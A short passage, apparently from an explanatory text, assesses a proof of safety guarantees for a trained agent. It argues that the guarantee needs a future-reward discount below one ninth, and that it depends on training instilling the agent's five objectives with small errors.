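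For a single decision, the proof works under fairly mild conditions. For a series of decisions, it requires safety margins that are possible only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. (One margin can be at most the fourth weight, w, but must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the relative value of a reward one step ahead and S is a total of more than 4w. This requires 8γ < 1 − γ, so γ < 1/9.) An agent that discounted the future so steeply would be of little use for long projects. The guarantee also depends on training giving the agent these five objectives with only small errors, which someone would have to show separately for each trained network.
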